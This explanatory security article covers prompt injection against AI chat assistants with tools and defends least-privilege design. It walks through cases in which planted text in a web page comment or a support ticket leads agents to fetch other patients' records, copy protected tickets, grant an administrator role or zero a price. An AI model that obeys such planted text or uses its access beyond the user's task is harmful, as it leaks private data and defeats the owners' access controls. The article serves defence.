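# Why access checks on AI chat features do not limit injected instructions, and how least-privilege tool calls do

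## How a chat message becomes an action, and what an injected instruction is

Many business applications now include a chat feature in which a large language model, a program that generates text, answers a person's typed requests. In many of them the model can also have the application take actions, such as searching a mailbox or refunding an order. Securing such a feature means controlling both who may use the chat and what the model may do. Developers have decades of practice at controlling who gets in, but controlling what the model does is newer and harder, because an outsider who never logs in can plant text in an email or a document that steers the model's actions. One of the main remedies is least privilege, a rule much older than language models, which says that a program should hold only the rights its present task needs.

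### From login to executed call

Suppose a company's support desk has a chat assistant, and an employee asks it to summarise this week's open tickets and email the customers waiting for a refund.

The employee has to log in first. This step is authentication, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorisation means granting that person access to particular things. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, illustrates the difference with a bank customer who logs in and then changes the account number in the transactions page's web address to someone else's. The login is still valid, but whether the other person's transactions appear depends on whether the bank's code also checks the customer's right to that account.

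Applications commonly authorise users by role. *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, by Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, describes how administrators attach permissions to roles and then make users members of those roles. Our employee is a support agent, a role that is allowed to use the assistant. The chat endpoint is the web address that receives the employee's message and passes it to the model, and the endpoint check is the test of login or role at that address. This check takes little computation and does its job well. But OWASP warns that roles are too coarse for decisions about individual objects, and advises developers to check permission on every request, for the specific object concerned. That advice is hard to follow at the chat endpoint because one message may lead to a dozen requests to other systems, none of which exists yet when the endpoint check runs.

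Once the employee passes the access check, the application sends the model the employee's message, any earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, all as text. A tool is a function in the application that the model can request, and the developer describes each one by its name, purpose and arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message and the developer pays for them as input. The model replies either in prose or with a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. Here the first call is probably a ticket search with a date range.

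At this point nothing has happened to any ticket. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code reads the call, runs the function, and sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far, the call and its result. If the model answers with another tool call, such as an email to the first customer, the application runs that too. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

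An application needs very little code between a model's tool call and its execution. In an OpenAI tutorial that demonstrates the mechanism, the sample code for an email tool passes the recipient and body directly from the model's arguments to the sending function, and rejects only tool names it does not recognise. OpenAI recommends a strict mode, which ensures that the arguments fit the declared format, but a correctly formatted address can still be the wrong one.

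Credentials are held in several places along this path. The employee's browser holds a session token from the login. The application holds a key for the model provider and the credentials each tool needs to reach its system, such as a database password or an access token for the mail server. The model normally holds none of these. It receives the tool descriptions and results but, as Anthropic points out, never the code behind a tool. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* also keeps secrets out of the process of the agent (a model running in a loop like this one) by having a proxy hold them and make the calls. Hiding a password from the model stops the model from leaking it but does much less to prevent misuse, since the model can still request the tool that uses the password.

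It also matters whose rights a credential carries. Solace's *Secure User-Delegated Tool Access* describes the simplest arrangement as one shared service account, so every user's request reaches the remote system under the same identity. Solace also documents an alternative in which each user consents once and the tool calls then run as that user. The token for such a call usually has a scope, which is a named set of rights such as read-only access to a mailbox.

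Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, so a single request can trigger several searches before the application receives a response. The developer's code can usually inspect these calls only after they have run.

### Text that works as a command

The ticket search in the example returns text from customers, or from people posing as customers, and all of it goes into the model's input. If a ticket contains a sentence addressed to the assistant and the assistant acts on it, that sentence is an injected instruction. An injected instruction is text from someone other than the user or operator that the model receives as data but follows as a command. The ticket's writer never sent a request to the chat endpoint, so the access check there examined only the employee, whom it correctly let in.

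*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for agents with tools, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the user's own input overrides the system prompt. In indirect injection, the instruction arrives inside third-party data that the model retrieves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application. The developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he complains that many people now take it to mean only the direct kind. Indirect injection is harder for access control to handle because the attacker is not the person the login identified.

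The name comes from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values that fill it in, so the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. The system prompt, user message, tool descriptions and tool results all become one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what should follow. As David C writes, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

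Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by labeling the parts of the prompt, training the model to give the developer's text priority, or trying to detect attacks before the model reads them. David C objects that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction itself, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. Willison adds that models do not respond the same way every time, so resisting one attempt is little evidence that a model will resist the next.

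People often want the data to steer the model, and better labelling would not obviously remove this difficulty. One of the legitimate tasks in the suite by Debenedetti and colleagues asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent must take the payment details from the file, so whoever wrote the file has some control over where the money goes. Even a perfect detector of imperative sentences would be of limited help against a false account number.

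### The compiler and the billing file

Security engineers ran into a version of this problem long before language models. In his 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also set the compiler to collect statistics about how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in a system directory, so they gave the compiler permission to write files there.

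The billing file was stored there too. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check had worked correctly, since the user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write in that directory. Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. Forbidding output to other directories would break legitimate uses. A special rule for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

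Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, but could not specify which one to use for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

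The arrangement that failed at Tymshare is called ambient authority. A program needs only to name an object and an operation, and the system supplies the permission based on which program or account is asking. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes the weakness to the separation between designating a resource and having authority over it. It also observes that, in practice, systems built on access lists attach rights to broad identities such as user accounts, so a program has the same rights whatever job it is doing. A tool call works in much the same way. The model produces a name with some arguments, and the application supplies its credential, no matter whose sentence led the model to produce the name.

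David C borrows Hardy's term and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" matters because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he sees no way to repair the model itself. He therefore recommends designing systems to reduce both the chance of an attack and its consequences. The chat feature is also more exposed than Hardy's compiler, because Hardy's user had an account and permission to run the program, while the author of a malicious support ticket needs neither.

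### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information include least privilege, under which every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a right may have been misused.

Saltzer and Schroeder apply least privilege to every program, not only to users. OWASP defines the principle as giving users the minimum they need, and a company could follow that definition for its staff while running an assistant that can open every mailbox in the company. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, so a single check at the chat endpoint does not satisfy it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings rather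 than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

A chat assistant's reach is the set of tool calls that an injected instruction could cause. David C recommends the pessimistic assumption that an attacker who can steer the model has direct access to its tools. If the support assistant can search all tickets and email any address, its reach includes sending any customer's ticket to a stranger. If the developer's code limits the recipient to the customer who opened the ticket, an injected instruction can only send email to that customer, even if the model obeys it completely. OpenAI recommends that when the application already knows an order number, the code should supply it instead of the model. This advice is meant to reduce the model's work, but it also limits reach, because an injected instruction cannot change an argument that the model cannot write.

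### Measuring a defence

Claims about defences need a common test, and AgentDojo has served as one since 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote 97 legitimate user tasks for them, along with 27 attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. Within each environment they paired every user task with every attacker goal:

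| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each security case, the agent works on the user's task and encounters planted text meant to make it pursue the attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment to see what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email or changed an appointment. The designers avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

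The two most important measures are utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is measured both with and without an attack. Under attack, the agent must complete the user's task without harmful side effects.

Attack success rate and task completion rate need to be read together. A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A model can also have a lower attack success rate because it lacks skill. If it tries to follow every injected instruction but can complete only half of what the attacker wants, its rate is 50%, and a more capable model that is equally susceptible will score worse. Debenedetti and colleagues saw this pattern in 2024 models, the more capable of which tended to be easier to attack. Those models, which newer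 ones have long since surpassed, completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present. Attacks succeeded against the best performers in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced the rate to 8%, or roughly 50 of the 629 cases.

Whether 8% is a good result depends on how hard the attacker tried. A defence can score well against a fixed list of attacks just because it happens to suit that list. An adaptive attack, which the tester revises in response to how the defence behaves, is a better test. AgentDojo lets researchers add adaptive attacks. It also allows a stricter count, in which a case counts as a successful attack if any one of several attacks succeeds.

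## When the tools have more rights than the person chatting

The endpoint check runs when a message arrives and determines only whether the loop of model and tool calls may start. After that, tool calls commonly use the application's own credentials rather than the user's. If those credentials allow more than the user's own permissions do, the chat unintentionally gives the user that extra access.

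### Reach

How much the user can gain depends on the assistant's reach, which is the overlap of two sets of calls. One contains the calls that the tools can express, meaning every combination of tool name and arguments that the application will accept from the model and try to run. The other contains the calls that the tools' credentials permit, meaning those that the database or mail server will carry out for whoever presents that password or token. In symbols:

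reach = calls the tools can express ∩ calls the credentials permit

Suppose the support desk's search tool accepts any customer number, and its database account can read all tickets but cannot delete any. The model can then read every ticket. To delete one, it would need both a tool that can issue deletions and an account with permission to make them. Without that permission, the database would refuse the call. If a tool accepts arbitrary database commands, the model can use it to do almost anything the account is permitted to do.

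Neither set depends on the user's role. A trainee and the head of support have the same access through the tools, even though the endpoint check has just looked up their roles. To make access depend on role, a developer has to either write code that accepts different calls for different users or have the tool present the user's own credential.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents permissions as a graph. User A has a link to A's own calendar but not to B's. The agent is a separate point in the graph with its own links. If one of them leads to B's calendar, A may be able to reach that calendar through the agent, just as the user in Hardy's example reached the billing file through the compiler.

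A tool call has the same access no matter why the model made it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists ordinary model error, as well as injection, as a trigger for damaging actions. For example, a model can confuse two customer numbers and open the wrong ticket without any attacker. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs. It was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, and SC Media reports that it is third on the 2026 list.

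An agent's access also tends to grow without anyone planning it. Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the job later expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants more access than the new job requires. Reviewers who approve tools one at a time can also miss what the tools allow together, since an agent with access to email, files, tickets and a code repository can combine them in ways that nobody approved.

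### A medical assistant that accepts any patient number

The security firm Quarkslab built a small demonstration application, FailMed AI, that clearly shows the gap. A patient logs in to a web page, sees some of their own medical information and can ask a chatbot about it. The chat route requires a login, and the model behind it has a tool that retrieves a patient's medical history and takes one argument, the patient number. The tool sends the database whatever number the model supplies, and the database returns the matching record.

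Quarkslab's testers logged in as patient 1 and asked for another patient's history, and the assistant displayed it. The tool accepted any patient number and the application could read every patient's data, so the assistant could reach the whole patient table. The testers didn't have to trick the assistant, because the system prompt did not forbid the request.

The testers then added a sentence to the system prompt stating that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. Next they gave the assistant a web page that looked like diabetes study data and contained a hidden comment with an instruction to retrieve another patient's history. The model requested the record, and the tool returned it.

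The added sentence did not change what the tools could access. It changed only how likely the model was to make a forbidden call, which also depends on the wording of everything else the model reads. The direct request openly contradicted the new rule, but the planted comment presented the same lookup as a step in analysing the study, which probably made the conflict less obvious. The model also had little to check the lookup against, because the prompt Quarkslab prints refers to "the currently logged-in patient" without giving that patient's number.

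Quarkslab shows single runs without success rates, and it used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Current models may well ignore that particular comment. But the tool would still return patient 2's record to any model that requested it, so a better model makes the leak rarer, not impossible.

In the lab, the person who supplied the page also read the answer. If an outsider had planted the page, the record would have appeared on an innocent patient's screen, and the outsider would have needed another way to retrieve it. The missing check therefore matters most when the attacker is a legitimate user, or someone with a stolen login, who wants more access than that login allows.

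### A role stated in the prompt

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns against using the system prompt as a security control. Developers who see this problem are often tempted to do so by writing the user's role and permissions into the prompt. An attacker who reads those details may learn something useful, but OWASP considers the more basic fault to be that the application has delegated its authorisation checks to the model.

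A role check in code compares stored values and gives the same answer every time, but a role in a prompt works only if the model identifies that the rule applies, works out what it means for the request and gives it priority over the rest of the input. *OrgAccess*, a test set of organisational permissions cited in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), showed that even GPT-4.1, a strong model in 2025, performed poorly when several access rules interacted. Explicit prohibitions are also unreliable. In adversarial tests, *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that models still selected a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model.

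Sometimes the prompt fails without any planted text. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the security firm built with Microsoft's no-code software and filled with invented customers and card numbers. The builders gave it restrictive instructions and chose an action that fetches one reservation rather than several, expecting this to limit each customer to one reservation at a time. When the testers asked for three consecutive reservation numbers, the model used the action three times and returned the card details for all three. Limiting each call to one reservation does little if the model can repeat the call with a different number.

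Tenable's agent also had too much write access. Its update action was meant to let customers change their dates or number of guests, but it also accepted a new price. The testers got the agent to reduce a $1,000 price to $0. Tenable recommends restricting write access to specific fields, even if a company has to split up its data to do so.

A sentence about permissions in the prompt can still prevent some pointless refusals and accidents, and Quarkslab recommends a strong system prompt. But a developer should ignore that sentence when working out what an injected instruction could reach.

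### Comparing the number or removing it

Both of Quarkslab's repairs use the patient's number, which the application had already recorded in the session at login but the vulnerable tool never read.

One repair keeps the patient number as an argument, but the tool compares it with the number in the session. If they differ, the tool returns an error to the model instead of data. After repairing the tool, Quarkslab retried the planted web page with the original, weaker system prompt, and the tool denied access. The other repair removes the argument, so the model can request only "the medical history" and the tool reads the patient number from the session.

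Removal is simpler and harder to get wrong. A developer who relies on comparison has to add it to every tool that takes a patient number, and nothing visibly breaks if one tool lacks it. The types must also match. In FailMed AI the model supplies the number as text, so if the session stores an integer, the code must convert one of them before comparing, or it will refuse everyone.

LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide to a widely used framework for building agents, shows how removal works. It warns that letting the model control a user ID may be a security risk. The developer marks the user ID as a value that the application will supply, and the framework leaves it out of the tool description sent to the model. When the model calls the tool, the application inserts the real ID before running the function. In the guide's sample code, this step overwrites any user ID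 already in the call, which matters because the model could still include one even though the description omits it. In its current documentation, LangChain recommends passing user IDs as context that cannot change during a run.

Comparison works better when a user may legitimately open several records. A doctor needs to say which patient to look up, so the tool has to accept a patient number, and the code must check whether that patient is one of the doctor's. Comparison also lets the application log each mismatch as a possible attack or a model error. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, the security guide for its agent-building kit, gives an example that compares the user ID in a call with the one in the session before the tool runs. Such a check works only if the arguments contain the information it needs, and a tool that takes a free-text search has no patient number to compare.

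Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and a doctor who treats 40 of them but is not a patient there. The table counts the patient records that the history tool could return in one user's session.

| Design | Patient's session | Doctor's session |
|---|---|---|
| Login check only | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Login check and a rule in the system prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number must equal the one in the session | 1 | 0 |
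| Number removed, session supplies it | 1 | 0 |
| Number must be on the user's own list | 1 | 40 |

Someone who steals one patient's password gets the whole clinic's records under either of the first two designs and one record under the others. The zeros mean that both of Quarkslab's repairs, copied unchanged into a tool for doctors, would make the tool useless, and a developer in a hurry might then remove the check. The counts also cover only one tool. If the assistant has an appointment tool that accepts any patient number, an attacker can still reach every patient's appointments. An injected instruction can also still use the legitimate user's own rights to reach the remaining record, or the doctor's remaining 40.

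### Shared service accounts

FailMed AI keeps its data in a small local database that the application can read in full. Larger organisations can create the same problem with a shared service account. OWASP gives the example of a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. Even if the document store has well-designed permissions for each employee, it cannot apply them, because every request comes from the same account.

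Google considers a service account appropriate when all users have the same level of access. An assistant that looks up the company's public holidays is a reasonable example. A read-only account also blocks all writes, no matter what the model outputs. When users have different rights, Google advises developers to add further controls. It also tells them to keep their own logs of who asked for what, because otherwise every action appears to come from the agent.

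The main alternative is a token that the user grants through OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. The remote system then applies the user's own permissions, so the token permits only calls the user could have made anyway. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* recommends this for most agents on Google's Gemini Enterprise platform, because they work in close conversation with a person. It warns that if such an agent uses a service account, a user can trick it into opening things the user has no right to see.

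Shared accounts seem to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 43% said their organisations relied on shared service accounts for AI agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to a piece of software (respondents could evidently give more than one answer). The survey also found that 74% thought agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The survey also covered agents in general, many of which have no chat user whose rights they could exceed.

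The user's limits can also be lost when one agent hands a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not tell it that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can confirm which program is calling, but cannot tell that a line in an email prompted the call. Microsoft therefore advises that each downstream service check roles and scope again on every call, rather than assume an earlier component has done so.

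### Tools that the caller could choose

So far, the application's developer has decided which tools the model gets. A flaw in Open WebUI, a platform for running AI chat on an organisation's own servers, let the caller choose them. An administrator can connect Open WebUI to outside tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models. The administrator can store an access token for each server and mark the server as private so that ordinary users can't use it.

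That restriction did not hold at the chat endpoint. NVD's *CVE-2026-45350 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, says that a chat request could name the tools to use. Open WebUI retrieved those tools without checking whether the caller had permission to use them, then ran them with the authentication token stored on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45350* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 and lists every version before 0.8.6 as affected. An attacker needed only a low-privilege account.

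Exploiting this flaw doesn't require injection. The user can ask the model to use a restricted tool by name. A model that perfectly resisted planted text would still comply, because the request comes from the user. The request would also pass the endpoint check, since the user is allowed to chat.

According to GitHub Security Lab (2026), one of its AI agents found the flaw and two staff members reviewed the finding. The lab reported the flaw to the project on 5 January 2026, and the advisory appeared in May.

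GCVE's *Open WebUI's chat completion API allows tool restrictions to be bypassed* (2026) describes a fix that came in two releases. Version 0.7.0 covered tools stored in Open WebUI itself. It looks up the caller's groups and rejects a requested tool unless the caller owns it or has a grant to read it, though administrators can bypass this check if a setting allows it. MCP servers remained exposed until version 0.8.6, which checks whether the caller has access to the server's connection. If not, Open WebUI skips the server and logs a warning, so it never uses the stored credentials for an unauthorised caller.

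These checks decide whether a person may use a tool at all. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes this from whether that person may make a particular call with particular arguments. FailMed AI would have passed a check like Open WebUI's, because every patient was supposed to have the history tool. Similarly, an Open WebUI user with access to an MCP server makes calls with the server's stored token, so the administrator has to consider everything that token permits before granting access.

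Session-based checks and tokens issued in the user's name both assume that the application has correctly identified the user. That assumption failed in CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in the AI platform of the workplace software company ServiceNow. The flaw let someone with no login impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do (MITRE, 2026). *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that, according to AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, attackers could also trigger AI agents' actions under the impersonated identity, including an administrator's. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts, and The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

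## When an injected instruction borrows a legitimate user's rights

An injected instruction can still use a legitimate user's rights after a developer has fixed every fault described so far. Suppose the support assistant identifies each employee correctly and calls every tool with that employee's own rights. An employee asks it to summarise a ticket, and the ticket contains an injected instruction to open another record. The ticket system confirms that the employee may open that record and returns it. Quarkslab's repair, which compares the requested record with the person in the session, does not help because the employee is entitled to the record. The instruction came from someone else, whose rights the system never checks.

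### The administrator's agent and the two tickets

The clearest public example comes from AppOmni, which also found the ServiceNow impersonation flaw. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, described a test of Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. Every identity in the test was genuine. ServiceNow's customers use its software for work such as handling IT tickets, and access control lists (ACLs) determine who may read each ticket.

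Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could open. One reads an incident ticket and summarises it. The other can read, create and update records across a broad family of task tables. Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The test then went like this:

1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket. Its description contained an instruction to copy in text from a second ticket, which the ACLs hid from that user.
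2. The administrator had the summarising agent process the new ticket, which is a routine job, and the agent read the description.
3. Now Assist's agents, running with the administrator's rights, read the protected ticket and copied its description into the low-privileged user's ticket.
4. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read the protected text.

The ACLs worked correctly throughout. They stopped the low-privileged user from opening the protected ticket directly, let the administrator read and edit both tickets, and let the low-privileged user read a ticket that this user had filed. The protected text was transferred in the third step, when the only identity on record was the administrator's. AppOmni points out that Now Assist agents by default run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read.

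ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to send the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni gives no success rates, and it has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. But ServiceNow did not dispute what the agents did. Nobody has reported a real victim, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

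### How a summariser came to edit records

Someone reviewing only the summarising agent would have found little to worry about. Its job was to read tickets, so the worst result of an injected instruction would seem to be a bad summary. The second agent, which the administrator had not asked for, did the editing.

Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery. When one agent can't finish a task, a component called the orchestrator searches for another that can and hands the work over. According to AppOmni, discovery depends on three settings, all on by default. The language model has to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same channel into one team. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow did when someone published it. Costello thinks most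 users, and even most platform administrators, don't know that the components behind this exist.

When discovery is on, each agent can use the calls of every discoverable agent on its team, within the invoking user's rights. A company that publishes a tenth agent to a channel may therefore expand what the other nine can do without editing any of them.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company called these intentional design choices. Costello largely agreed, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. This is a fair description of the software but a weaker defence of the defaults, because customers who published agents without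 changing any settings got a shared team of agents that could discover one another.

AppOmni's main advice is to run powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2025) recommends the same mode for sensitive or critical actions. A separate property can override supervised mode by making a whole workflow run without supervision. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists that property as off by default, and AppOmni advises leaving it off.

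AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into teams by task. In Costello's test, the injected instruction would then have reached an agent that could read tickets, but no agent on its team could have edited them. The instruction might still have misdirected the summary, and AppOmni concedes that an attacker can still use any ability that team has. But unlike supervision, separate teams do not depend on a busy administrator noticing that a proposed edit looks odd.

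### Giving the agent fewer roles than the user

In December 2025, a month after AppOmni's findings appeared, ServiceNow shipped a setting called role masking, according to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. Without it, an agent running as the invoking user inherits all of that user's roles. With it, an administrator writes a list of approved roles for each agent, and the agent gets only the roles that appear both on that list and among the user's own:

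agent's roles = invoking user's roles ∩ approved roles

ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) describes how administrators can set such lists for a workflow, the agents it calls and some of their tools. Each list can only remove roles. Listing a role that the user lacks has no effect, so masking cannot give a junior employee extra access.

Masking would probably have blocked the worst of AppOmni's results. An agent whose approved roles do not include the right to assign roles cannot make anyone an administrator, even in an administrator's session. Masking protects less against the copied ticket, because a record-editing agent needs some role that can read and edit tickets. If that role covers the protected ticket, the agent can still copy it.

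ServiceNow also lets a company run an agent as an "AI user", a fixed account with its own roles. Masking does not apply to such an agent, and ServiceNow notes that a company can use this option to give it elevated access, which recreates the problem of the shared service account.

### Restricting the chat to senior staff

Letting only senior people use the assistant would not have stopped the injected instruction in Costello's test, where only an administrator could already open the channel. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) warns customers: "A common source of confusion is assuming that ACLs define agent actions." The ACL on an agent determines who may start it and does not affect what the agent does afterwards.

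Restricting the chat means that fewer people can misuse it on purpose, and a thief who steals a junior employee's password can't open it. But it doesn't stop an attacker from submitting a malicious ticket, which requires only the right to file one, and the remaining chat sessions belong to the users with the most rights.

Suppose a support desk has 20,000 tickets. Its 50 support agents have a role that lets them read 2,000 ordinary tickets. Its two administrators have that role and a second one that lets them read all 20,000. The table shows how many tickets an injected instruction could open in each kind of session.

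| Who may use the assistant | Possible callers | Support agent's session | Administrator's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the desk | 52 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Administrators only | 2 | No session | 20,000 |
| Support agents only | 50 | 2,000 | No session |
| Everyone, with the AI agent masked to the support role | 52 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Restricting the assistant to administrators cuts the number of callers by 96% but leaves the worst case at 20,000 tickets. Every remaining session has an administrator's rights, so any injected instruction that works will have them too. The overall risk could fall if the two administrators use the assistant no more than before, since there would be fewer sessions to attack. But it could rise if they start using it to process the tickets that 50 colleagues used to summarise, because much more text from strangers would then enter the sessions with the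 most rights.

Barring administrators from the chat feature would limit an injected instruction's reach more than barring everyone else would. Few companies would want to do that, and they don't have to, because masking limits an administrator's session to the same 2,000 tickets. An administrator could get much the same effect by using a second, ordinary account to read tickets and email.

### Two official accounts of what goes wrong

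The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OWASP have both published guidance that applies to this case, but from different starting points. The NCSC guidance starts with the model, which its author, David C, sees no way to fix. He is therefore wary of vendors who promise to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that look for known attack phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword them. He prefers to rely on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

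He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would have stopped the copying in AppOmni's test. After reading the low-privileged user's ticket, the agent could still have filed tickets, as that user could, but it could not have opened the protected one.

Applying the rule everywhere would stop agents from doing some legitimate work. An agent that summarises tickets from twenty customers would be left with only the rights that all twenty share, which may be almost none. An administrator who wanted it to merge duplicates would have to merge them by hand. Lowering the agent's rights also doesn't protect private text that the model has already read, because the model could still repeat it wherever it is allowed to write. The rule also requires a record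 of who wrote each piece of text, which many systems do not keep in a form that a tool call can use.

OWASP's entry on excessive agency focuses on the application, and it would apply even if someone fixed prompt injection. The ServiceNow test had all three excesses that OWASP names. The functionality was excessive because a summariser could get records edited. The permissions were excessive because it ran with an administrator's full roles, although the job needed only read access to one ticket. The autonomy was excessive because the edit went ahead without anyone confirming it.

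OWASP advises that actions on a user's behalf should run in that user's context and "with the minimum privileges necessary". In Costello's test, Now Assist met the first requirement but not the second. Much of the usual advice about letting agents act as the user covers only the first requirement, which stops users from exceeding their own rights through the agent but leaves all of those rights available to whoever wrote the ticket.

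OWASP also separates measures that prevent excessive agency from those that only reduce the harm, and it puts logging and rate limits in the second group. A rate limit would have done little in the ServiceNow test, because the whole theft took one read and one write. David C sees more value in logs, because attackers usually need several attempts, and a run of failed tool calls may expose them before they succeed.

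Newer guidance takes a similar position. For its list of risks, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said the ranking and the incident record matched most clearly on excessive agency. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on adopting AI agents. TechInformed reports that the agencies describe a confused deputy scenario and warn that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

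### When an injected instruction can steal data

A team that has to approve an assistant needs a quicker test than counting every tool call it could make, and Willison offers one for data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

The team has to apply the test to everything the agent can use in a session, because tools that are harmless separately can leak private data when combined. Sometimes a single product is enough. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that carried the private data out. A tool that reads a mailbox has access to both private messages and text from anyone who knows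 the address, so it would need only the ability to send mail to create the same risk.

The test is useful partly because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often a model will fall for an injection. Willison rejects products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and in a later post he rejects 99% as well, arguing that a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. Removing one of the three conditions works even if the model follows every injected instruction it reads. He thinks the easiest one to remove is usually the model's way to send data out, and he says that when researchers found such flaws in commercial assistants, vendors mostly fixed them by closing off that route.

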